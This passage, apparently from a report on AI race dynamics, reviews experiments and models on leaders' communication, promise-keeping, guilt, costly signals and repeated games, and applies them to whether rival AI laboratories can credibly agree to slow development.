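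Greijdanus and colleagues interpret this as a way of preparing for an unpleasant confrontation. They studied attitudes rather than choices in a contest, and AI companies don't have the students' reason to expect contempt. But the finding suggests that how a laboratory prepares for a meeting with a rival matters as well as the meeting itself. A chief executive whose colleagues spend the previous day recalling the rival's past behaviour may arrive less willing to believe its promises.

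### When leaders talk to each other

*Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* (Heine and Riedl, final version 2026) reports the closest experimental counterpart to a conversation between chief executives. In the experiment, 360 people in Maastricht competed in groups of four over 15 rounds. Each person received 120 tokens per round and could spend them to improve their group's chance of winning 1,920 tokens, or 480 per member. Under the formula for such contests, the members of a group should together spend 120 tokens per round if they care only about their own earnings.

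In one condition, the groups had no leader. In the other four, the computer randomly chose one member of each group to invest first, in view of the other three. In two of these four, which Heine and Riedl call leading by example, the group shared any prize equally. In the other two, the leader received the whole prize and could divide it as he or she liked. In one condition of each pair, the leaders of the two rival groups could chat privately for 45 seconds before investing. The other members could not talk to anyone.

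Groups overspent in all five conditions, investing on average almost three times the predicted 120 tokens. When leaders led by example, groups spent less if the leaders could talk, and their spending fell further as the rounds went on. When leaders controlled the prize, talk made no significant difference to spending, which tended to rise over time.

Even in the successful condition, where leaders talked and led by example, groups did not spend significantly less than groups with no leader. Leaders mostly increased spending when they couldn't talk, so their conversations may have done little more than cancel that increase.

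Talk between the leaders did, however, influence members who took no part in it. Under leading by example, members whose leaders had talked invested less than members in any other condition with a leader. Across the experiment, members tended to invest more when their leader did. Two leaders who agreed to hold back could therefore have led their members to do the same by visibly investing little, although the fall in the leaders' own investments was not statistically significant.

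Leaders who controlled the prize could also set an example, but many used the prize to reward members for fighting. Heine and Riedl found that most divisions were close to equal, but leaders gave less to members who had invested less than the leader had. When these leaders could talk to their rivals, each additional token a member invested was associated with about 1.3 more tokens from the prize if the group won.

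Such a reward reduces what a member gains by saving tokens. Suppose each group spends about 350 tokens and wins half the time. A member who spends one more token gets back about 0.34 tokens through the group's better chance of winning. The leader's reward adds about 0.63 on average, so the member recovers almost the whole token. Members therefore have little financial reason to save their tokens, even if their leader has just agreed with the rival that both groups should spend less.

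Rewards are probably not the full explanation, because groups spent similar amounts under the two kinds of leader when the leaders couldn't talk. Leaders who both controlled the prize and could talk also responded to the rival's spending. For every 100 extra tokens the other group had invested in the previous round, these leaders invested about 12 more. Heine and Riedl found no significant response of this kind in the other conditions with leaders. If one group broke an agreement, or appeared to, this reaction could have helped restart the fight.

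Chief executives are more like the leaders who controlled the prize, since they influence bonuses, promotions and share grants. Unlike any leader in Maastricht, they can also cancel a project or cut its computing budget, so they don't need to rely on employees to copy their restraint. But they cannot supervise every decision, and a manager who expects a bonus for an early release still has a reason to shorten the safety tests. If two chief executives agree to slow down, each may also have to change what their company rewards, for example by no longer tying bonuses to release dates.

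## Promises, guilt and keeping one's word

Even if two chief executives change what their companies reward to suit an agreement, nobody can force either of them to keep it. Standard theory predicts that each will break the promise as soon as doing so benefits them. The Barcelona students who played a prisoner's dilemma behaved much as the theory predicts. In other experiments, though, most people kept their promises even when it cost them money.

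Economists have two main explanations for why people keep non-binding promises. One is guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect. The other is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. The difference matters for laboratories because guilt aversion can restrain a laboratory only if that laboratory thinks its rival believed the promise.

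### How guilt can change a choice

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, treat guilt as a deduction from a person's material payoff:

utility = own payoff − γ × (what the other person expects − what the other person gets).

The expectation here is the decision-maker's estimate of what the other person expects to get. The deduction applies only if the other person gets less than that. γ measures how sensitive the decision-maker is to guilt and is zero for someone who feels none.

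They apply this to a game between two people, A and B. A can stay out, which gives each of them 5 dollars, or trust B. If A trusts B, B can keep 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or cooperate and keep 10. When B cooperates, A gets 12 dollars with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. So if A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B cheated.

A selfish B would take the 14 dollars, and an A who foresaw this would stay out. Suppose B believes that A puts the chance of cooperation at τ, and so expects 10τ dollars. If γ is the guilt B feels for each dollar A expected but didn't get, taking the money is worth 14 − 10γτ to B. Cooperating is worth 10, so B cooperates if γτ is above 0.4.

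In the experiment, B's estimate of A's confidence averaged 46 per cent when nobody could send messages and 64 per cent when B could. At 46 per cent, taking the money is worth 10.55 to a B whose γ is 0.75, slightly more than cooperating. At 64 per cent it is worth only 9.20, which is less than cooperating. If a promise raised this B's estimate by that much, B would prefer to keep it, even though breaking it would still earn B 4 dollars more.

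The formula also applies to the prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories. Suppose laboratory B is careful and thinks laboratory A will be careful with probability p. B then expects 4p points, but gets 0 if A races. Racing is worth 5 − 4γp to A and being careful is worth 4, so A keeps its promise if γp is above 0.25. If A's γ is 0.5, A keeps its promise only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent sure that A will be careful.

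Guilt can therefore remove greed, but it does much less about fear, because a laboratory that expects its rival to race has little reason to feel guilty about racing too.

### What a written promise did

Charness and Dufwenberg tested the idea with students in Santa Barbara, who each played the game once with an anonymous partner. In some sessions B could write A a message before playing, and in others A could write to B. The researchers also ran a version in which staying out paid 7 dollars instead of 5, which made trusting B less attractive.

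| Who could write | Payoff for staying out | A trusted B | B cooperated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| B | $5 | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| A | $5 | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Nobody | $7 | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| B | $7 | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B raised trust and cooperation, but messages from A had no significant effect. Only B had anything important to promise, so contact alone doesn't seem to have been enough to raise them. A laboratory that urges its rival to slow down is in A's position, and its message may achieve less than a promise from the rival would.

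Of the Bs who promised to cooperate, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who sent another message or none. The students also guessed what their partners believed, and earned 5 dollars if they were close. In all five conditions, the Bs who cooperated gave higher guesses of how much A expected of them than the Bs who did not, as guilt aversion predicts.

Promises had only a modest effect on these guesses, however. On average, Bs who had promised guessed that A's confidence was 63 per cent, and those who hadn't guessed 55 per cent. By the formula, that difference would change the choice only of people with a γ between about 0.63 and 0.73, which is a narrow range to explain a gap of 46 percentage points in behaviour. The guesses may understate the effect, since each B was guessing the average confidence of all the As who had chosen to trust, not that of their own partner alone.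 But the gap may also have arisen because people who already meant to cooperate were more willing to promise, or because people felt bound by the promise itself.

Charness and Dufwenberg reject the last possibility. They find that Bs who made the same guess were no more likely to cooperate when they could write than when only A could. They also point out that nobody feels guilty about bluffing in poker, where no one expects the truth.

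### Separating the promise from the expectation

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, objects that people's guesses about what others expect of them could result from their own behaviour. Someone who already plans to cooperate may assume that others expect it. And since a promise normally creates an expectation, an experiment that only allows or forbids messages can't show which of the two matters.

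He separated the two by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money, and most promised to cooperate if the choice was theirs. Half of the deciders then got a new partner. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partner didn't know about the switch. A partner who had received a promise would therefore expect as much after a switch as before.

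Deciders who had made a promise cooperated 73 per cent of the time with the person they had made it to. They cooperated only 54 per cent of the time with a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, although their estimates of what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases. They cooperated almost as often, 52 per cent of the time, with a new partner who had received no promise, even though they thought this partner expected less. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word. He adds that they may do so to avoid guilt, but that the guilt comes from breaking an obligation and not from disappointing an expectation.

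A laboratory can get into a similar position by changing its chief executive. The rival may still count on the old promise, but the new chief executive never made it. If Vanberg is right, the successor will feel much less bound than the predecessor did.

### Evidence that expectations matter too

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, argue that Vanberg's switch broke the personal link between the person who made a promise and the person who received it. Deciders may care about expectations they created themselves but not about those a stranger created. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had found no effect of expectations in games without promises, which fits this reading.

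Ederer and Stremitzer kept the link and varied the expectation in another way. A decider wrote to a recipient, who chose whether to take part. Both then learned whether the decider had a 5/6 or only a 1/6 chance of being able to pay the recipient. A recipient who fully trusted a promise of 12 dollars would expect 10 dollars in the first case and 2 in the second. Deciders chose what to do if they were able to pay, so their choice and the promise they had made were the same in both cases.

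They were more generous when the recipient had reason to expect more, but mostly if they had made a promise. The formula gives the same result. For a decider with a γ of 0.75, breaking the promise saves 4 dollars, but the guilt is equivalent to losing 7.50 dollars if the recipient expects 10 dollars, and only 1.50 if the recipient expects 2. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of their participants felt no guilt of this kind.

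The type of promise may explain some of the disagreement. Vanberg's students exchanged promises, which made them something like parties to an agreement, while in the Santa Barbara game only one side could promise. When researchers later switched partners in the Santa Barbara game, people kept someone else's promises about as often as their own, as the expectation account predicts. Laboratories may therefore keep a mutual agreement because they feel obliged to, but follow through on a one-sided announcement more because they don't want to disappoint those who relied on it.

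The two accounts also differ on how a laboratory should word a pledge and how a rival should respond. If expectations matter most, a pledge full of exceptions will bind the laboratory less because it leads others to expect less, and a rival that publicly dismisses the pledge makes it easier to break. If keeping one's word matters most, the rival's disbelief makes little difference.

Some of the cooperation attributed to promises may come from conversation in general. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, cite an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters that used the Santa Barbara payoffs. In it, 54 per cent of those whose messages reached their partner cooperated when they could write whatever they liked, compared with 52 per cent when they could write about anything except the experiment.

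### When two people make the promise together

Everyone in these experiments decided alone. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the Santa Barbara game at Ohio State University with both individuals and teams of two. The two members of a team chatted by computer, agreeing first on a message to the other team and then on what to do. They played five rounds, each against a new opponent, and learned the results only at the end.

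Teams and individuals made clear promises to cooperate about equally often, in 56 and 57 per cent of cases. Individuals kept 60 per cent of these promises, and teams kept 27 per cent. The teams' promises meant very little, because even teams that couldn't send messages cooperated 21 per cent of the time.

The receiving teams didn't fully allow for this. They trusted in 30 per cent of cases without messages and in 53 per cent with them. Trusting a team's promise earned 2.70 dollars on average, less than the 5 dollars for staying out, while trusting an individual's promise earned 6 dollars. Some receiving teams knew the risk and wanted to take a chance on the higher payoff. A laboratory that judges a rival company's promise by its experience of promises between people could also trust it too readily.

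The teams that made promises seem to have thought the other side had some trust in them. In the sessions where Nielsen and colleagues asked, these teams put the other side's confidence at 58 per cent on average, against 63 per cent for individuals, a difference that was not significant. Teams therefore seem to have a lower γ in the formula, rather than a lower estimate of what the other side expects.

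The teams' conversations support this. Members who wanted to take the money usually said that it paid more, and their partners usually agreed. Members mentioned guilt or feeling bad in 15 per cent of the cases where they kept a promise and 8 per cent of those where they broke one, which is not a significant difference. In one team that took the money, a member asked whether this made them a bad person, and the other answered that it was "worth the guilt". The coders found no team that talked about cooperating to be consistent with its message. Of the teams that chose not to cooperate, 54 per cent had decided this before writing to the other side, and about a third of those still promised to cooperate.

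Nielsen and colleagues tested whether team members broke promises out of loyalty, to earn more for their teammate. They let one member decide alone while a silent teammate received the same payoff. Loyalty does not seem to explain the broken promises, because these deciders cooperated 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for teams that discussed the decision. The rate was 65 per cent if the two teammates had first solved word puzzles together. Individuals playing only for themselves cooperated 45 per cent of the time.

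The discussion therefore probably weakened the promise by giving each member someone who approved of breaking it. The silent teammate may have strengthened it, because this person could usually work out from the payoff what the decider had done, and the decider may not have wanted to look dishonest. Nielsen and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. They ran these sessions two years after the others, but new sessions with individuals gave a cooperation rate of 51 per cent, so a change in the student population is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

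They also report that an experiment by Kagel found a similar gap in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds. The last round is a good test of a promise because nobody has future cooperation to protect. With communication, individuals cooperated in 43 per cent of last rounds, and teams never did.

### Promises to outsiders

A promise to a rival is also a promise to someone outside the group, and people may feel less bound by it for that reason. Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2024) studied this in *A stranger in a strange land* with 384 students in Rome. They randomly labelled each student red or blue and had them play Vanberg's game, including the switch of partners. The students made decisions individually, so the experiment tests the effect of belonging to different groups, separately from the effect of deciding as a team.

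Among students who stayed with their chat partner and had not exchanged promises, 39 per cent cooperated with someone of their own colour and 28 per cent with someone of the other colour. Among those who had exchanged promises, the figures were 69 and 68 per cent. Promises closed the gap between colours, but talking in general did not, since direct contact raised cooperation by about the same amount within and between colours.

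Students' reason for keeping a promise seemed to depend on who had received it. When their new partner had the same colour, they kept promises 69 per cent of the time, whether they or someone else had made them, which suggests that they cared about the partner's expectations. When the partner had a different colour, they kept their own promises 68 per cent of the time, but those made by another student of their own colour only 53 per cent of the time. Charness and colleagues interpret this difference as a commitment to one's own word. The case with different colours is also closer than Vanberg's experiment to the situation of the new chief executive, who inherits a colleague's promise to an outsider.

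The researchers asked another 53 people how appropriate it was to break such a promise. Fifty-seven per cent gave the harshest rating if the other person belonged to the same group, but many considered it only somewhat inappropriate if the person was an outsider.

So people can feel bound by a promise to an outsider, at least when the two groups have no history and no conflicting interests. A randomly assigned colour is a very weak form of group membership. Red students did not gain when blue students lost, and no one had to answer to colleagues for the result. Employees of rival laboratories have much stronger reasons to put their own side first, and we can't tell from this experiment whether promises would outweigh those reasons.

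### Whether guilt survives competition

A laboratory whose leaders feel guilt might lose to one whose leaders don't, because guilt costs money. Pereira, Lenaerts, Han and colleagues have studied this problem with evolutionary models, in which players meet repeatedly and copy successful strategies. In their 2017 paper *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a guilt-prone player that has defected too often loses some of its payoff, as in an apology or self-punishment, and may then change its behaviour. Players who feel guilty whatever the other does lose out to those who feel none, but cooperation can spread if players show guilt only towards those who show it too.

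A simplified example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier shows why. Two laboratories meet for ten rounds and both race in the first. A guilt-prone laboratory then loses c points and is careful from the second round on. Two such laboratories earn 2 points each in the first round and 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 38 − c each. A shameless laboratory that keeps racing against a guilt-prone one earns 2 points in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 47. The shameless laboratory earns more, so others will copy it.

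Now suppose that guilt-prone laboratories reform only if their rival also shows guilt. Against a rival that shows none, they keep racing, and both sides earn 20. Guilt is then an advantage as long as c is below 18. But if c is too low, fakers take over, because a laboratory can apologise every time it races and carry on racing. This would earn it 47 − 10c against a laboratory that believed the apologies, which is less than 38 − c only if c is above 1. Guilt can therefore persist when c is between 1 and 18 points.

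Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, compare guilt that responds to what others feel, which takes effort to find out, with guilt that depends only on one's own conduct. They find that both kinds can survive over a wider range of costs when players interact mainly with their neighbours in a network. Guilt-prone players can then form clusters that protect them from exploiters. A few laboratories that all compete with one another would probably have less of this protection.

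These models show when guilt could persist, but they don't test whether anyone at a laboratory feels it. They also assume that players can see whether a rival is suffering a loss for its past conduct. Rivals can see the loss when a company cancels a profitable product after breaking a promise, but a chief executive who apologizes in an interview may lose nothing.

### Whether a promise can bind a company

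Charness and Dufwenberg's results have led some to suggest that partners need formal contracts less than economists thought. Nielsen and colleagues reply that this is probably not true of organisations. A company has no feelings, and decisions about when to release a model usually pass through several people, who can reassure one another that breaking a promise is justified, as the two-person teams in Ohio did over chat.

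However, a company's leaders and employees do have feelings, and a leader sometimes decides alone. The deciders with silent teammates are the best evidence that acting for others doesn't in itself make people break their word. Geng, Weiss and Wolff (2011) found something similar for elected leaders. Those who had made promises to voters felt partly bound by them and took less for themselves, while those elected on self-descriptions without promises took as much as people chosen at random. But these leaders had made their promises to their own side. A chief executive who promises a rival to slow down may have to disappoint investors and colleagues to keep that promise, and guilt towards them would make it harder to keep.

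A public promise to be careful could avoid some of this conflict, because employees hear it too. Some may have joined the company because of it, so breaking it would let down the leader's own side as well as the rival. On both accounts of promise-keeping, the leader would have more reason to keep it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included a promise to both sides at once.

The evidence supports the sceptics when a group discusses whether to keep a promise, but is more encouraging when the person who made the promise also decides whether to keep it. Even in those experiments, though, people stood to gain only 4 dollars or euros by breaking their word. The formula would give the same answer if both that gain and the other person's loss were a million times larger, but nobody has shown that real guilt grows in proportion. A chief executive may also feel less guilt towards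 a large company than towards a student across the room.

Employees who feel bound by a promise can argue for keeping it, but they can also resign or speak out if the company breaks it, which would harm the company. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a laboratory would do better to be careful if breaking its promise meant losing staff worth more than one point, even if its leaders felt no guilt.

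The team experiments provide little evidence about how often this would happen, because members had no way to leave or to warn the other side. They could refuse to agree, in which case the computer picked one of them to decide. Teams failed to agree on whether to cooperate in only 3 of 385 decisions. Dissent may be more common at a laboratory, where people have more at stake than a few dollars, although dissenters there could also lose their jobs.

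## Costly signals and trust built over time

A laboratory that plans to race can promise restraint as easily as one that plans to be careful, and guilt about breaking that promise gives its rivals only limited protection. Rivals therefore have reason to look for evidence that a racing laboratory would find hard to fake. Such evidence can come from acts that require a sacrifice, or from a record of conduct over time.

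### What it means to trust a rival

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy laboratory has the preferences of the assurance game, and an untrustworthy one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Trust is a matter of degree, because a laboratory can assign any probability to its rival being trustworthy.

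A trustworthy laboratory may still race if it fears its rival. To predict what laboratory B will do, laboratory A has to consider both B's preferences and how far B trusts A.

### Why an equal cost proves nothing

Suppose laboratory A will be careful if it believes laboratory B is trustworthy, and will race otherwise. If A races, B also races and gets 2 points, whether or not it is trustworthy. If A is careful, a trustworthy B is also careful and gets 4, while an untrustworthy B races and gets 5. Being trusted is therefore worth 2 points to a trustworthy laboratory and 3 to an untrustworthy one.

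Now suppose B can send a signal that costs both kinds of laboratory the same. If it costs less than 2 points, both kinds send it and A learns nothing. If it costs between 2 and 3, only an untrustworthy laboratory gains by sending it, so the signal ought to alarm A. If it costs more than 3, neither kind sends it. A can tell the two kinds apart completely only if the signal costs a trustworthy laboratory less than 2 points and an untrustworthy one more than 3.

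A signal can be useful even if some untrustworthy rivals also send it. In the assurance game, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will be careful. If A starts out thinking that only one rival in five is trustworthy, and every trustworthy rival sends the signal, then seeing it makes A two-thirds sure of B as long as seven in eight untrustworthy rivals would lose too much by sending it.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

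The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state sinks costs when it does something costly up front, such as mobilising troops, and bears that cost whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it would bear a cost only if it broke its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for abandoning.

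Fearon was writing about threats, where a large sunk cost can be convincing because a state that cares a lot about a disputed territory will usually spend more to be believed than a state that is bluffing. With reassurance, under the payoffs above, the untrustworthy side gains more from being believed, so spending a lot of money is, by itself, weak evidence of a laboratory's goodwill.

Tied hands work better here, because even an untrustworthy B would keep its promise if it would lose more than 1 point by breaking it, as in the earlier example of staff who leave over a broken promise. A could then rely on the promise without trusting B. A trustworthy laboratory that ties its hands also takes a risk. If A raced after all, B would have to choose between accepting the penalty and being careful alone, so B has good reason to make its pledge conditional on what A does.

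*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these ideas to AI. It adds costs that the sender pays in instalments, and costs that it pays at the start but can later reduce by how it behaves. The last kind seems well suited to reassurance. Suppose a laboratory spends 3.5 points on research into how its models work. A careful laboratory uses the findings and recovers 2 points, so the signal costs it 1.5, while one that races ignores them and loses the full 3.5. These invented figures meet both conditions.

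### Tests, inspectors and delays

Safety tests cost a careful laboratory and a racing one about the same to run. Publishing the results is riskier for a laboratory that has cut corners, because it is more likely to have something embarrassing to report. This holds only if the laboratory can't choose which results to publish. A pledge made before testing to publish every result from a fixed set of tests is therefore better evidence of care than a favourable report afterwards.

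Outside inspectors make it harder for a laboratory to be selective about what it reveals. Suppose any laboratory that lets them in loses 1 point through staff time and the risk of leaking secrets. A trustworthy laboratory gains 2 points from being believed, so it will accept. An untrustworthy laboratory gains 3 points, but only if the inspectors don't discover its plans. If they discover them with probability q, it expects a net 3(1 − q) − 1 points, which is negative when q is above two-thirds. Inspectors with too little access to reach that probability would not deter it. And if the risk to trade secrets raised the loss above 2 points, trustworthy laboratories would refuse too, which would make them look untrustworthy.

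Delaying a model unilaterally is the most visible of these signals. *Decoding Intentions* discusses Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as an example. In the payoff table, both kinds of laboratory lose 2 points by being careful while the rival races, so a delay would distinguish them only if a racing laboratory had more to lose from falling behind. This is plausible, because a lead is worth more to a laboratory that plans to exploit it than to one that would slow down as soon as its rivals did. Postponing a release while continuing to train is a weaker signal, because the laboratory gives up some sales but little of its lead, which a racing laboratory could easily accept.

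Rivals might instead test each other while only part of the payoff is at stake. Suppose development has two stages, and the first carries a quarter of the payoffs. A is careful in the first stage and stays careful in the second only if B was careful too. An untrustworthy B would be careful in the first stage, because it would lose a quarter of a point by doing so and then gain 2.25 points by exploiting A in the second. It would be careless in the first stage only if that stage carried more than three-quarters of the payoffs. Laboratories that have cooperated on small matters, such as the format of a safety report, may therefore have learned little about what a rival will do when much more is at stake.

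### How repetition changes the trust needed

In that example, B knows when it has reached the last stage. When a relationship has no known end, even a laboratory with prisoner's dilemma preferences may have a lasting reason to be careful.

Suppose that after every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so that a relationship lasts five rounds on average. Under a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, a laboratory is careful until its rival races, and then races in every later round. Two laboratories that follow this strategy can each expect 4 points per round, or 20 in total. A laboratory that always races against grim trigger gets 5 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 13 on average, while its rival averages 8. Two laboratories that always race average 10 each.

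If A thinks B follows grim trigger with probability π, and will otherwise always race, following the same plan is the better choice when

20π + 8(1 − π) ≥ 13π + 10(1 − π).

This gives π ≥ 2/9, so A needs to be only about 22 per cent sure of B, compared with two-thirds in the one-off assurance game. Whether B expects the relationship to last and has settled on the same plan now matters more than whether B is trustworthy in Kydd's sense. Talk can help laboratories settle on a plan, even when each round has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

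The calculation assumes that A can see what B did. In practice, A may see only a signal, such as a late release or a change in hiring, and may misread it. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) studies the effect of communication in this situation.

### One conversation or many

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) first described the experiment in a working paper of the same title. It involved 458 people at the University of Konstanz, who each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner and an 80 per cent chance of another round. The computer misreported each choice 10 per cent of the time, and a player's points depended on the partner's reported choice. Cooperating earned 30 points if the partner was reported to have cooperated and 0 if the partner was reported to have defected. Defecting earned 37 or 17, respectively.

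In one version, players also saw their partner's actual choice. In another, they saw only the reports about both players, and in a third, they saw only the report about their partner. Some pairs never talked, some chatted for two minutes before the first round, and some also chatted for 40 seconds before every later round.

Errors like these make grim trigger risky. If both players cooperate, there is a 19 per cent chance in each round that at least one of them appears to have defected. Over five rounds the chance rises to 65 per cent, so a player who reacted to reports would often end a good relationship over a mistake. Dvorak and Fehrler calculate that a player needs to be 40 per cent sure that the partner is following grim trigger when the partner's real choices are visible, and 76 or 77 per cent sure when only reports are.

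In every version of the experiment, one conversation sharply raised cooperation at the start. Cooperation stayed high when players could see each other's real choices. When they saw only reports, which could contain errors, it declined much more quickly after one conversation and remained stable only if they could talk before every round. Laboratories are closer to the versions with errors, so a summit at which chief executives agree to slow down could produce a good start that later misunderstandings undo.

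The chats suggest how repeated talk prevented this. Dvorak and Fehrler looked at pairs that had cooperated so far, and compared messages sent after the first sign of a defection with messages sent when all had gone well. When players saw only the report about their partner, they mentioned the bad report in 64 per cent of cases. In 44 per cent, they gave information indicating that they had cooperated, compared with 9 per cent when nothing had gone wrong. Players could convey both facts by saying they had earned 0 points, since only a player who cooperated could earn 0. The partner could not verify any of this, but could now treat the event as a possible error.

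Players seldom made explicit promises or threats. In the version with visible choices and a single conversation, both coders found a proposal for mutual cooperation in 54 per cent of the texts and an acceptance in 69 per cent, but a promise in only 4 per cent and a threat of permanent punishment in fewer than 1 per cent. When players could talk before every round, much of the conversation was small talk. Talking therefore seems to have worked mainly by letting players agree on a plan and later explain apparent breaches of it.

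Dvorak and Fehrler also mention studies of real cartels. In the sugar cartel described earlier, members used the weekly meetings partly to establish whether anyone had cheated. The cartels examined in another study all relied on members to report their sales truthfully. Laboratories might likewise need regular meetings to explain events that look like a breach, such as a large chip order that a rival interprets as the start of a new training run.

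### Whether talking makes forgiveness too easy

Repeated talk could also weaken cooperation. If a laboratory breaks an agreement, both sides would do better to talk, forgive the breach and start again than to race forever. A laboratory that foresees this may expect to cheat without being punished.

Economists have looked for punishments that the injured side would not want to waive. Dvorak and Fehrler describe one in which the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. It also works with the payoffs used here and an 80 per cent chance of another round. If both laboratories are always careful, each expects 20 points in total. A laboratory that races once gets 5, then 0 for being careful while its rival races, and then the usual 4 per round. Its expected total is 17.8, so it does better by not cheating. Once it has cheated, it expects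 16 points from accepting the punishment and 14.8 from refusing it for a round, so it accepts. The injured laboratory expects 21 points if it carries out the punishment and 20 if it forgives at once, so it has no reason to waive it.

For two AI companies, this might mean that the one that broke a pause has to sit out the next round of development while the other catches up. The companies would find this hard to agree on after a breach, when they disagree about what happened. It would also fail if that round could decide the race.

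In Konstanz, the chance to talk again didn't reduce cooperation. Players who could talk became more likely to let an apparent defection pass and to return to cooperation after punishing one. Other experiments that Dvorak and Fehrler review had mixed results. Andersson and Wengström observed slightly less cooperation in a two-stage game when players could talk again between the stages, while other researchers found no harm or a benefit.

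### The same comparison with an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) repeated part of this experiment with 234 students at two British universities. Most of them knowingly played against a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same as in Konstanz, but there were no errors. The table shows how often people cooperated, using Anwar and Georgalos's recalculated figures for Konstanz.

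| Experiment and partner | No talk | One chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and Fehrler, human partner | 26% | 79% | 90% |
| Anwar and Georgalos, AI partner | 49% | 84% | 85% |
| Anwar and Georgalos, human partner | Not tested | Not tested | 76% |

The errors made cooperation harder in Konstanz, so the differences within each row are more meaningful than those between rows. With an AI partner, one chat raised cooperation by about 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round raised it by about 36. Between people in Konstanz, chatting before every round raised cooperation by 11 points more than a single chat did.

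Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further talk added little because the chatbot was so reliable. It opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, whether or not it could talk, and when cooperation broke down, the human nearly always defected first. Yet people who couldn't talk to it cooperated only half the time. A laboratory that is willing to hold back may likewise fail to win its rivals' cooperation if it never tells them so.

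Conversation also changed which strategies people used. The next table shows the estimated share of people following each one. Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

| Plan | AI, no talk | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
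| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other conditional plans | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Talking nearly eliminated the strategy of always defecting. The shares of players using other strategies are less certain, because someone who always cooperates and someone who follows grim trigger behave identically until somebody defects. In the two groups that could chat with the AI, fewer than one round in six followed a defection and could be used to distinguish these strategies. People's conditional cooperation with other people is probably the better guide to how laboratories would behave, because laboratory leaders have no reason to expect a rival to be as dependable as the chatbot.

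Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept conditional promises to cooperate in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, but carried out threats to punish in only half of the cases where the partner defected. These figures combine what people and the chatbot wrote, although the paper describes them as a pattern in human behaviour. The test of threats covers 108 cases, all from chats held before every round. People made threats in only about 14 of their 849 turns in those chats (1.6 per cent), so the chatbot must have made most of the empty threats.

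Another weakness of the experiment is that the students who couldn't talk to the AI were in Birmingham, while those who could were in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to make no difference, and the effect is large enough that it probably isn't just a difference between universities. They also cite a study by Boczoń and colleagues of a four-player dilemma, in which a chat beforehand raised the initial cooperation rate from almost zero to nearly 100%. This is encouraging for a race with more than two laboratories. But Camera and colleagues found no gain from structured promises among strangers who could observe only their group's overall behavior.

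### What a penalty adds

The players in these experiments could punish a partner only by refusing to cooperate later. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) add a penalty for breaking a promise. They build on their earlier model of a race, in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

In that model, the developers do best as a group by racing when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, they learn to be careful without any intervention. Between those levels, they race even though they would do better as a group if all were careful.

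Before the race, each pair of laboratories can agree to be safe, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If a laboratory signs and then races, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. A laboratory that declines to sign and races openly is not punished. In the simulations, 100 laboratories copy successful strategies. Some never sign, and either always race or always act safely. Some sign and then race anyway. Others sign and keep the agreement but race against any laboratory that declined, and some of these also punish laboratories that break it.

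With the prize values given earlier and a risk of 50 per cent, two laboratories that keep their word get 50 each. One that declines to sign gets only 37.5 against them, because they race too. Declining is therefore unattractive, but a laboratory that signs and then cheats gets 75 if it goes unpunished. The penalty cuts the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the partner by 0.3, the partner still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops, which helps explain why some cheats survive in the simulations when punishing slows the partner this much.

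Han and colleagues compare this system with blanket regulation, which punishes every unsafe developer whether or not it has promised anything.

| Risk of a setback | Blanket penalties | Penalties only for breaking an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cheap, strong penalties suppress racing that would benefit developers | Developers decline to sign and race openly |
| Lower part of the range from 33% to 78% | Racing remains common if punishing is expensive | Racing is less common |
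| Upper part of that range | Mostly careful | Mostly careful |
| Above 78% | Mostly careful | Mostly careful |

Voluntary agreements therefore do better in the first two rows. At a risk of 60 per cent, they reduced racing for most combinations of penalty size and cost to the punisher. At 75 and 90 per cent, both systems produced care. The pattern was similar when an institution imposed the penalty, though a penalty half as large worked less well in the middle range.

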